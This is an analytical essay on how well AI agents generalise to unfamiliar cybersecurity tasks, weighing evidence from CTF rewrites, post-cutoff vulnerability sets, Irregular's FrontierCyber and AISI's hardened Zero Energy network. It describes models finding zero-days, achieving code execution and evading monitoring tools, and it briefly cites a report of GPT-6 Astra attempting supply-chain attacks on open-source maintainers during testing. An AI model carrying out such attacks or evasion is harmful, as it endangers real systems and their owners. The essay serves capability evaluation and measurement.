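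The team then tested the trained Transformer policies on networks of other sizes, keeping the attacker's behaviour and the rules the same. The score is the average percentage of machines that the attacker does not control. A policy trained on 10 machines scored 97.6 on networks of 40, the same as a policy trained on 40. The policy trained on 20 machines scored 95.5 on networks of 40, which means that the attacker controlled about 1.8 machines on average instead of just under one.

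Moving the policy from networks of 40 machines to networks of 10 caused rarer but more serious failures. The average score fell by one point, to 92.8, but the policy scored 16 on at least one of the 1,000 test networks. The standard deviation in the results table implies about ten such failures. The paper's discussion gives a much smaller standard deviation, which is incompatible with a score of 16. These rare failures matter more than the average to a firm that has only one network.

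The task was easy to transfer. Each turn, the attacker can attack only one machine, picked at random, and the defender can restore one. The defender always knows which machines the attacker controls. Restoring whichever machine the attacker has just taken over would probably work well on a network of any size. The defender also gets no information about which machines are connected, so changing the connections doesn't alter the form of its input.

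In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Nyberg and Johnson (2024) trained message-passing defenders for CAGE-2, a richer simulator, and tested them on versions of the network with staff machines added or removed. The defenders worked on these versions without further training, but defenders trained specially for each version did better. A firm would have to decide whether the higher performance was worth retraining the defender whenever its network changed.

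*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actions. Its defender represents the network as a graph and treats each action as an edit to that graph, such as removing a connection, so neither its input nor its output depends on a fixed list of machines. It beat leading RL approaches by a wide margin in many environments, after both slight and major changes. According to a table of earlier work in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, the defender's score was about four times the baseline.

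### One defender for five parts of a network

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents TERLA, an extension meant to let existing agents defend altered networks without being redesigned. TERLA turns the defender's observations into a graph and compresses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines the network has. The agent then chooses among five actions that name no particular machine, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule selects the machine that matches the description, using only the alerts that the defender can see.

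They used the later CAGE-4 simulator, in which five defenders each protect a different part of a larger network. Four parts have up to 16 machines and the fifth has up to 48. Ordinary PPO agents, one trained for each part, reduced the penalty by 58% compared with no defence, as did five separate TERLA agents. A single TERLA agent, copied to all five parts, reduced it by 69%, possibly because it could learn from experience in every part. TERLA agents acted only 6–7% of the time, against about a third for the ordinary agents, which should mean less disruption for the network's users.

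This is good evidence that one policy can defend networks of different sizes, but the agent wasn't tested on an unfamiliar network. The single agent trained on the same five parts that it later defended, although the number of active machines varied between episodes. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the graph, because a hand-written rule in TERLA chooses the most compromised machine, which is a large part of a defender's job. A comparison using the five actions without the graph would have helped. Dudman and Bull did rule out TERLA's modified rewards and timing as the explanation, since ordinary agents given both reduced the penalty by only 5%.

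### How far the simulators resemble real networks

Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but a simulator may omit what makes the real task hard. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drawing on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists. They complain, among other things, that simulators often give defenders information that no monitoring tool could reliably supply, such as whether a machine is compromised. The defender in Yawning Titan receives this information.

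Many simulators also simplify timing by having the attacker, the defender and ordinary users take turns. On a real network they all act at once, and a repair may take minutes or hours. Simulated attackers usually follow fixed strategies, and Hicks and colleagues expect defenders trained against them to be brittle.

The simulators may also have faults. Hicks and colleagues note that several research teams have found fundamental problems in the CAGE-2 simulator, and that a later version corrects some of them. An agent can learn to exploit such a fault, and its score may then drop when the network changes, even if its defensive skill has not declined.

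Researchers have started to test these agents in more realistic settings, such as the cyber range used in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). A British defence research programme earlier tried to transfer an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that it had some success, but that the transfer took significant engineering effort.

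## Challenges rewritten or published after training

The performance of ReAct, the LLM agent tested in NetSecGame, barely changed when the company's addresses did, but that test used only one new set of addresses and a kind of attack that probably appeared many times in its model's training data. Researchers have since tested LLM agents on unfamiliar tasks in two other ways. They have rewritten old challenges to look different but keep the same solution, which shows whether an agent depends on surface details. They have also used vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training data ended, which shows whether an agent depends on remembered answers.

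### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, introduced Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites the program in a CTF challenge but leaves its behaviour and its flaw as they were. Take an invented program that checks a password:

```
def is_password(word):
    return word == "maple"
```

One of the tool's changes is to insert loops that never run:

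```
def is_password(word):
    for k in range(len(word) - len(word)):
        word = word + "x"
    return word == "maple"
```

The new loop never runs, because its number of repeats is the length of a word minus itself, which is zero. Both versions therefore accept only "maple", even though the loop appears to corrupt the password. The tool's own insertions are much harder to understand, with nested loops and conditions that take careful analysis to recognise as false.

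The researchers took 16 Python challenges from the public collections Cybench and Intercode and produced 24 versions of each, counting the original. They chose challenges that models from earlier in 2025 already solved reliably, since they would have learned little from making an unsolved challenge harder. They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four also ran with a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, so every percentage below is an average over 1,040 attempts.

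| Change to the program | Original names | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four insertions combined | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Replacing every name in a program is the closest equivalent here to renumbering a network. It lowered the agents' success rate by less than one percentage point, which is within the sampling error, so these agents were not relying on helpful function names such as "encrypt". Most single insertions left the success rate near or above 90%.

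When the tool combined the four kinds of insertion, agents succeeded in 64% of attempts, well below the roughly 82% expected if the separate losses had simply compounded. The tool could put new insertions inside earlier ones, which may have made the original program harder to pick out. Longer programs don't explain the gap, because the tool kept the total amount of inserted code about the same as for one kind of insertion.

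Replacing the names as well lowered performance by another eight points, possibly because agents can search for meaningful names to find the important parts of a cluttered program, and renaming prevents this. The confidence intervals for the two results overlap slightly, so this extra drop is less certain than the others.

The averages also slightly overstate the agents' ability, because three of the 16 challenges only require running the program, which nearly every model did successfully in every version. If we assume that agents always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was about 56% with the combined insertions and about 12% with the obfuscator.

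### Brittleness or a harder task

A large drop in performance shows brittleness only if the underlying problem stays nearly the same. All 24 versions contain the same flaw, but for most of these challenges the problem also includes reading the program. The obfuscator encrypts the program's text strings, replaces its names and compresses the result, so an agent or a person would have to unpack the program before starting the original challenge. Honarvar and colleagues describe the versions as ones that "differ dramatically in how easily they can be solved". They did not test any people, so there is no human drop to compare with the agents' drop.

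The token limit seems to have mattered a great deal, since agents ran out of tokens in 97.9% of failed attempts and submitted three wrong flags in only 1.1%. The limit was 200,000 tokens, which was generous for the original challenges, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed 250 times as many in their CTF tests. Honarvar and colleagues interpret the token figures as meaning that agents had to work harder and didn't usually make errors of logic. That may be right, although an agent that keeps repeating the same failed steps also runs out of tokens. Repeating the test with several token limits would show which explanation is correct.

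Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge show that a small error can decide whether an agent succeeds. Both times, the model quickly identified that the program was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it. In one attempt the script worked, and the model solved the rest fairly easily. In the other, the script had a syntax error, and the model tried several useless approaches before writing a correct script. By then it had too few tokens left to finish. With a larger token budget, it might well have solved the challenge both times.

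The combined insertions are harder to classify. The program doesn't need unpacking and remains readable, though tedious. Agents sensibly used nearly twice as many commands as on the original challenges, many of them to search the code for particular words. A person would probably need longer too, but it isn't obvious that a skilled programmer would fail a third of the time. This drop may therefore partly reflect brittleness, whereas the obfuscator's drop is mostly what one would expect from adding a difficult step.

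The high reasoning setting did little to help overall. It improved GPT-5.1's performance somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and made almost no difference to Kimi K2.

### How much a published solution helps

Rewriting a challenge does not remove the advantage of having seen its solution. The same attack works on every version, so a model that has memorised the attack can still use it after recognising the challenge. The original task description, which the tool doesn't rewrite, may be enough for the model to recognise the challenge.

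Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, give a rough idea of how large the advantage could be. They tested six models on 658 public challenges. Where they had found a contestant's written solution, they gave it to the models as a hint, with the flag removed. The models solved an average of 168 challenges without the hints and 217 with them. The best of the six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 36.2% without hints and 46.4% with them.

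Only 150 of the challenges had a matching solution, so the average gain of 49 challenges is larger than it looks, at about a third of those 150. Contamination probably couldn't add much more than this for models of that generation, since a solution in the prompt should help more than one in the training data.

Models also learn techniques from old challenges that help them solve other ones. Zhuo and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on 486 records of successful attempts, after removing challenges that appeared in their tests. Its average success rate on three other collections of challenges rose from 22.0% to 31.9%.

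Their work also shows that an alteration meant to preserve a task can accidentally make it easier. While collecting training records, they varied details such as port numbers and file locations and added irrelevant code. Over four attempts, one model solved 211 challenges in the varied settings and 169 in the unchanged ones. Some of the unchanged settings were faulty, and random changes sometimes repaired them.

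### Vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data largely ends. An agent that depends on remembered answers should do better on vulnerabilities disclosed before that date than on later ones. Researchers can test this with real software because the public CVE catalogue gives each listed vulnerability a number and a date. The dates are imperfect, because a project may publish a fix before it announces the flaw, and a CVE number may be reserved months before anyone publishes the details.

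*SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 vulnerabilities from before the training cutoff with 15 from after it, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both old models by then. GPT-4o repaired one more vulnerability in the later set than in the earlier one, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired one fewer, a difference of 6.7 percentage points in each case. Differences this small are almost no evidence for or against contamination.

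*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) offers a more informative comparison. Agents tried to reproduce known Linux kernel flaws without internet access. Many of these flaws had public explanations and even working attack code from before the cutoff of 30 September 2024. The researchers first checked that the older and newer flaws were of similar kinds. For example, flaws that depend on precise timing made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one. There was no significant difference in the agents' success between the two groups.

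This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of memorization in that task, but it can't exclude a moderate one. With 50 flaws in each group and a success rate of about half, for instance, the margin of error on the difference would be around 20 percentage points. Agents did significantly worse on flaws that depended on timing or on the order in which a program uses and releases memory. Informative notes from the developers who fixed a flaw made success more likely.

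*PentestEval* (2025) divides its tasks by each model's own training cutoff, which is sensible because a flaw can be old for one model and new for another. But its later group also includes flaws that have never been in the catalogue. If those are simpler or stranger than catalogued flaws, a performance gap between the groups would partly reflect the kind of flaw rather than its date.

Another solution is to keep the answers private. *VEX-Bench* (2026) asks agents whether a vulnerability in a software component is exploitable in the product that uses it. Security experts wrote the answers, so an agent can look up background on the web without finding the answer. A separate check found no meaningful evidence that the models had memorised the material behind the tasks. This approach protects the answers even if the vulnerabilities are old, but it requires a lot of expert labour.

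### Which kinds of challenge agents fail

If the type of flaw matters more than its date, a benchmark's overall average may not show what agents find unfamiliar. DeepRed, the benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, has ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each on its own virtual machine. Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with at most 60 actions per attempt. GPT-5.1 Codex Max passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, compared with 22% for the next best model and 5% for the weakest.

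According to the paper, agents did best when a challenge began with a common website flaw and continued with privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers from an ordinary account). They did worst when they had to find something less standard, such as an unlinked directory or an unusual service. This matches the claim that agents do worse in unfamiliar situations, but the results for individual challenges support that claim less clearly.

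| Challenge | Includes both a web flaw and privilege escalation | Checkpoints passed, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Whitedoor | Yes | 24.6% |
| Quick | Yes | 23.5% |
| SysAdmin | Yes | 22.8% |
| Jan | No | 21.4% |
| Aria | No | 17.3% |
| Todd | No | 15.6% |
| Nexus | Yes | 15.2% |
| HelpDesk | Yes | 14.8% |
| Thirteen | No | 12.9% |
| Fuzzz | No | 10.1% |

The five challenges with the common pattern average about 20%, and the other five about 15%. Nexus and HelpDesk follow that pattern but score lower than Aria, which requires the agent to find data hidden in invisible characters. The checkpoints also represent different amounts of work. The difference is in the expected direction, but ten challenges are too few to establish that unfamiliarity caused it.

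The action records point at least as much to poor persistence and memory. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed. Others reached an ordinary account and searched for the final flag without trying to gain the administrator privileges they needed. Agents also often repeated work because they rarely saved intermediate results, even though the attacking machine kept its files throughout the attempt.

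The 35% is a poor estimate of what the best agents could do, even at the time of the test. To control costs, the researchers excluded models priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and they used one general scaffold for every model. However, some scores may be too high, because solutions to all ten challenges were public. The researchers filtered these solutions out of web searches but could not rule out that the models had seen them in training.

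In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) re-examined claims that agents perform nearly as well as people on web challenges. They chose 30 challenges covering 14 types of vulnerability from a collection whose makers had withheld the official solutions, and solved all 30 by hand. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, attempted each challenge once and solved 19.

Three agent designs running GPT-5 also solved 19 challenges each, but under an easier rule that required only one success in three attempts. The best design combined a planner, an executor and an evaluator, and succeeded in 53 of its 90 attempts (59%, compared with Claude Code's 63%). A simpler design with only the executor succeeded in 45 of 90. It solved the same 19 challenges at least once, but only 12 of them in all three attempts, compared with 16 for the best design. With the older GPT-4.1, the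 simpler design solved only 9 challenges, so the number solved depended far more on the model than on the design.

Claude Code and the GPT-5 agents tended to fail on the same types of flaw. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that this reveals fundamental limits in how LLMs reason about security. Their own analysis of the failures is more mixed, because several had little to do with reasoning:

- In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. The planner recognised all three of these challenges, but the agents had no browser in which to carry out the attack.
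- Blind SQL injection involves extracting information from a database through many small, indirect answers. As the exchanges grew longer, the agents lost track of them.
- Race conditions depend on the timing of simultaneous actions. The GPT-5 agents could only act in sequence. Claude Code could have worked in parallel but did not realise that it needed to.
- Business logic flaws are mistakes in an application's rules, such as a shop that accepts the same voucher twice. The agents mostly looked for standard technical flaws and never worked out what the application was supposed to do.

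Cross-site scripting and blind SQL injection are among the best-documented web vulnerabilities, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the failures on them. It is a much better explanation for failures on business logic flaws, because each flaw is specific to one application and the agent can't find it by trying a list of common attacks. However, the evidence comes from only three challenges, and the benchmark has just one race condition.

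The planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agents exploited 19 of those. Three of the four they failed to exploit were the cross-site scripting challenges, so a browser might have raised the total to as many as 22. In the remaining seven challenges, neither the planner nor Claude Code recognised the vulnerability. A better model might solve that problem, as the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 suggests, but a better scaffold may not.

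### ExploitBench and a newer set of flaws

The models tested in Evolve-CTF, DeepRed and the web challenges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a website's code, into working attacks. It covers 41 flaws and divides progress into 16 stages, ending with arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, publicly available models stopped well short of the last stage, while an unreleased preview model reached it for 18 of the 41 flaws.

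By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 100% for the new model of the same name, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for ordinary users. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%.

One attempt suggests that memory contributed to the perfect score on old flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to achieve code execution. Socket, a security vendor, considers this impressive but weaker evidence that Astra can solve an unfamiliar problem.

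OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, so it built an internal set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) |

Astra's score is 61 points lower on the newer set. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty, since OpenAI did not match the two sets for it. OpenAI also notes that some of the newer flaws may not allow code execution under the test conditions, so the highest achievable score is unknown. If only 12 of the 20 flaws were exploitable, for example, an ideal agent would score 60%.

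The scoring may also differ. Socket describes the original score as combining the capabilities an agent demonstrated across five attempts at each flaw. For the newer set, OpenAI reports a rate of code execution, which must be an average over repeated attempts or targets because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws. If the original score counts the best of five attempts, scoring Astra the same way could raise its 39% to about 92%, assuming its failures are random. If it always fails on the same flaws, its score would not change. Scoring could therefore explain most of the gap or none of it. With only 20 flaws, the margin of error on 39% is also large, at about 21 points either way if repeated attempts at a flaw nearly always have the same result.

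If the stated cutoff is accurate, Astra cannot simply have remembered published attacks on the 20 flaws in the newer set. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have learned from any public account. Irregular reports that it found others in real products. But Astra may have known V8 very well from years of public research, or adapted techniques that people had used against similar flaws. The flaws are new instances of a known type in one of the most closely studied programs in the world, so the result may not carry over to software that few people have written about.

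Comparing the two models on the same set is more reliable than comparing the two sets, because both models then face the same flaws. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the older set to 33.5 on the newer one, whereas it should have shrunk if Astra had overtaken Sol mainly by remembering more old attacks. Some of that growth came from a limit of 300 turns, which OpenAI blames for Sol's very low score. If we use Sol's 11.5% from runs that hit fewer limits, the lead is still 27.5 points, but with only 20 flaws we can't be confident that it really grew. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and has kept the newer set internal, so outsiders can't easily check the figures.

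OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, which it calls a novel benchmark, to test whether agents could work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. Claude Opus 5 solved 12.5%.

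## Real software and hardened networks with no planted route

Rewritten challenges and catalogued vulnerabilities have known solutions. Even an agent that has never seen the solution can count on one existing, which helps considerably. In two sets of tests from late 2026, agents had no such assurance. Irregular gave them real products to attack and AISI gave them a hardened company network, and the testers had not planted a way into either.

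### What a planted route gives away

Suppose a puzzle designer has hidden one flaw among ten programs. An agent that has ruled out nine of them knows the flaw is in the tenth and can spend the rest of its budget there. Now suppose nobody has hidden anything, and each program independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of containing a flaw the agent could use. After the agent fails on nine programs, the chance for the tenth is still 5%, and there was about a 60% chance from the start that none of the ten had a usable flaw. This second agent has to judge where to look and when to give up without knowing whether there is anything to find.

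Puzzle authors also give clues, whether or not they mean to. If a puzzle contains three files, all three are probably there for a reason, whereas most files on a real company's server have nothing to do with an attack. Authors usually test a puzzle by solving it with techniques they know, and those techniques are likely to be in a model's training data. This is true even if the puzzle is kept private. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes internal challenges with custom network protocols and one-off encryption schemes. Their contents are unfamiliar, but they were still designed to be solvable.

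Removing the planted route therefore tests more directly whether an agent can work out an attack that nobody has worked out for it. The new attack may still consist of well-known steps in a new order.

The main disadvantage is that failures are hard to interpret, and much less informative than successes, because the target may have no usable flaw.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* fixes the system and the objective but lets agents find their own route. It would be simpler to let them hunt for zero-days in any software they like. *FrontierCyber* accepts that such finds are strong evidence of capability but argues that they don't make a benchmark, because the results depend on the choice of system, timing, tools, the operator's setup and luck. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for example if the vulnerable code never runs in typical deployments. Once somebody discloses a flaw, it is no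 longer a clean test for the next model.

FrontierCyber will also become less novel over time. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days that Irregular is reporting to the affected companies and projects, so later models may learn about them in training. This doesn't affect the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models attempted the same snapshot of the benchmark.

### Astra and Sol on real products

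Irregular carried out its September 2026 evaluation with OpenAI, the developer of both models. The evaluation used three suites: FrontierCyber; CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios; and Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 well-scoped tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
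| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did far better on well-scoped tasks than on real products. Sol scored 70 percentage points higher on vulnerability research in the Atomic suite than on FrontierCyber as a whole, and Astra scored 62 points higher. This fits the claim, but the gap doesn't isolate generalisation. Nobody matched the two suites for difficulty, some FrontierCyber challenges may be impossible, and the Atomic figures are averages over attempts while the FrontierCyber totals count challenges solved. Atomic scores are also capped at 100%, so Astra's real advantage on those tasks may be larger than the table suggests.

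Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, a model from about two months earlier. This improvement is harder to reconcile with the claim that agents can do little more than repeat what they have seen. If that were true, a better model should have gained mainly on familiar kinds of task. Some of the improvement may still come from challenges that involve known vulnerabilities.

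Astra's zero-days are better evidence, because no public account of them existed. Irregular describes three in general terms. One was a memory error in a widely used open-source database, which Astra turned into an attack that could run code on the server. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, so this flaw alone would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

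The third flaw, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Astra studied the phone's software, tested its idea on databases it had made, and confirmed that the attack worked before touching the target message. This is a sensible way to work without a published solution, and it avoids the careless errors that spoiled many earlier agents' attempts. However, Irregular chose the examples, so a typical attempt may look worse.

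GLM-5.2, a much weaker model, shows the familiar pattern more plainly. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the model, which Irregular ran on its own machines, did best on the Atomic tasks. Three of the tasks it solved required it to adapt after its first approach failed.

### What the difficulty tiers measure

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Astra did much better on Easy challenges but also solved more of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. If the tiers measured difficulty for these models, success should fall from each tier to the next.

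Chance could explain the difference between Sol's 14% on Easy challenges and 17% on Hard ones. Socket reports seven Elite challenges, which leaves 219 in the other three tiers. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, like the totals, at most about 65 of those 219 can be Easy, because Astra had only 86 successes. The margin of error on Sol's 14% is then at least 8 points either way, so the 3-point gap doesn't show a real difference.

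Astra's improvement over Sol was very uneven, and chance is a less convincing explanation for it. Astra's odds of success were about ten times Sol's on Easy challenges, but only about two and a half times on Medium and three times on Hard. The Easy tier seems to contain many challenges that were slightly too hard for Sol but that Astra could solve. There is no similar sign that Medium challenges are easier than Hard ones.

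Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty. Its SOLVE+ scheme, one tool for such predictions, scores how hard an offensive security challenge is based on the obstacles between the attacker and the objective. Such a score is easier to get right when the assessor knows the route. On a real product without a known flaw, the assessor has to guess whether a flaw exists and how hard it will be to find. How formidable or simple the product looks is an unreliable guide, because either kind might contain a careless mistake or no flaw at all.

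The challenges that are hard for people may also differ from those that are hard for models. Reading a lot of undocumented code is exhausting for a person, but it may be easier for a model than a short task that needs a particular tool. Testing skilled people on the same 226 challenges would help to distinguish this explanation from poor predictions, but would be expensive.

Seven Elite challenges are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Zero successes is compatible with a true rate as high as 41%, at 95% confidence. If Astra were as likely to solve an Elite challenge as a Hard one, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, so the Elite tier is probably harder for Astra. On the same assumption, Sol would fail all seven 27% of the time, so its zero successes don't show that the tier is harder for Sol.

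Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI says that a model reaches its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September. This need not contradict Irregular's finding, because OpenAI also had evidence from its own tests, and "hardened" covers a wide range of targets. But a reader who sees that a model has defeated a hardened system should check which protections that system had.

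### Longer attacks and evasion

Most FrontierCyber challenges concern a single product, but an attack on a company usually takes many steps, and a mistake in one can make the next one fail. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that benchmarks of isolated tasks miss this dependence between steps, along with the complexity and uncertainty of real operations. The suite therefore requires an agent to plan a whole attack in a constructed environment, carry it out and recover when part of it fails.

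Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It did not succeed reliably, though. Its average success rate was 59%, or about 66% excluding the scenario it never solved. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the average is more relevant than the number of scenarios solved at least once.

Performance on evasion, which means avoiding the tools that watch for attacks, barely changed between the two models. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once and succeeded in every attempt in the other two Atomic domains, so the two challenges it never solved must both be evasion challenges. There are too few evasion challenges to show that progress has stopped, but the contrast with Astra's large improvement everywhere else is striking. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can usually see whether an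 attack has worked, but may get no sign that a monitoring tool has recorded it.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's tests put the agent in a whole network. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, takes place on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route to the objective. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, a newer version in 6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two Claude versions could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

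AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cybersecurity, helped review its design. Diario TI, relying on another outlet's summary, says the NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective.

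Zero Energy's network has three separate Active Directory forests, one for ordinary corporate work, one for managing the network, and one for research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, the same job the directory server does in the invented thirty-person firm. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and permissions, so an administrator in one forest does not automatically control another. Zero Energy also signs or encrypts its internal traffic, reserves one workstation for the most powerful accounts, and runs software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines.

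The agent began on its own machine, with a connection to the network but no account on it. It had to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password in the research forest, as proof that it could control the Windows machines there. AISI told it nothing about how to do this, and ran every attempt without internet access.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
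|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, shortly before its release. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

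GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its successful runs and made the model look unreliable.

AISI's description of the runs is more direct evidence about novelty than the success rate is. The agents formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a working tool, they built or repaired one. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on any earlier range. These runs also look very different from what the *International AI Safety Report* had described, which was agents that lost track of the operation and couldn't recover from simple errors. But AISI's description is too general to show how much of each attack was new and how much came from published research on Windows networks.

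AISI's forecast also suggests that the range was hard. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to complete it. The forecasters knew the network well and had not yet seen the results. However, AISI has underestimated the pace of progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. A later estimate roughly halved that time, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted.

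GPT-6 Astra also did better on Zero Energy, where it completed every uninterrupted run, than on Irregular's tests, where it solved 38% of FrontierCyber and averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench. One reason may be that a network offers more places to look than a single product does. If each of 20 services had an independent 10% chance of containing a usable weakness, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. However, a network attack may require several weaknesses in a row. The budgets and targets also differed, so the comparison shows only that the lack of a planted route did not by itself make an attack unlikely to succeed.

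### How hardened the network was

AISI had meant the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside. A router configuration error let them make their connections look internal, so they could reach protected services straight away, though still without an account. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The runs therefore provide evidence about what the agents could do from that point on, including going from no account to control of the research forest, but not about whether they could have got past the outer defences.

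The error also weakens the argument from AISI's forecast, since AISI predicted how models would do on a somewhat harder network than the one they were tested on. But real networks contain mistakes like this one, which AISI's review had missed.

Several protections were weaker than a careful company might have them. AISI had turned off virtualisation-based security, a group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, because it did not work well on simulated machines. Credential Guard makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory, which attackers commonly do to move through Windows networks. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so by November the agents could have been using flaws that already had a fix. Such flaws would not count as zero-days, though they might still have been new to the models, which could not look them up.

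No security team watched the network or responded to the attack. A team would have time to act during a 15-hour intrusion if it noticed, and Irregular's flat evasion score is some reason to think it might notice. Tests with active defenders examine this directly.

Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy also differs from a normal company in being small and having no cloud services, real users or leftovers from old systems. It isn't clear whether these differences made the task easier or harder. Old systems and careless users give an attacker more ways in, but a larger network also has more dead ends. Most organisations now use cloud services to check who is logging in, and agents might find those less familiar than the long-established Windows systems in the test.

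The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its public versions. The results therefore may overstate what a customer could do with Astra, but they still measure the models' ability. AISI regards them as a lower limit on that ability, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results.

### What twelve successes can support

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate on Zero Energy is p and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹². The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance is only 2.5%:

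p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The data are therefore compatible with any success rate from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra, eleven successes in eleven completed runs give a lower limit of about 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure, which is probably too harsh, lowers the limit to about 62%.

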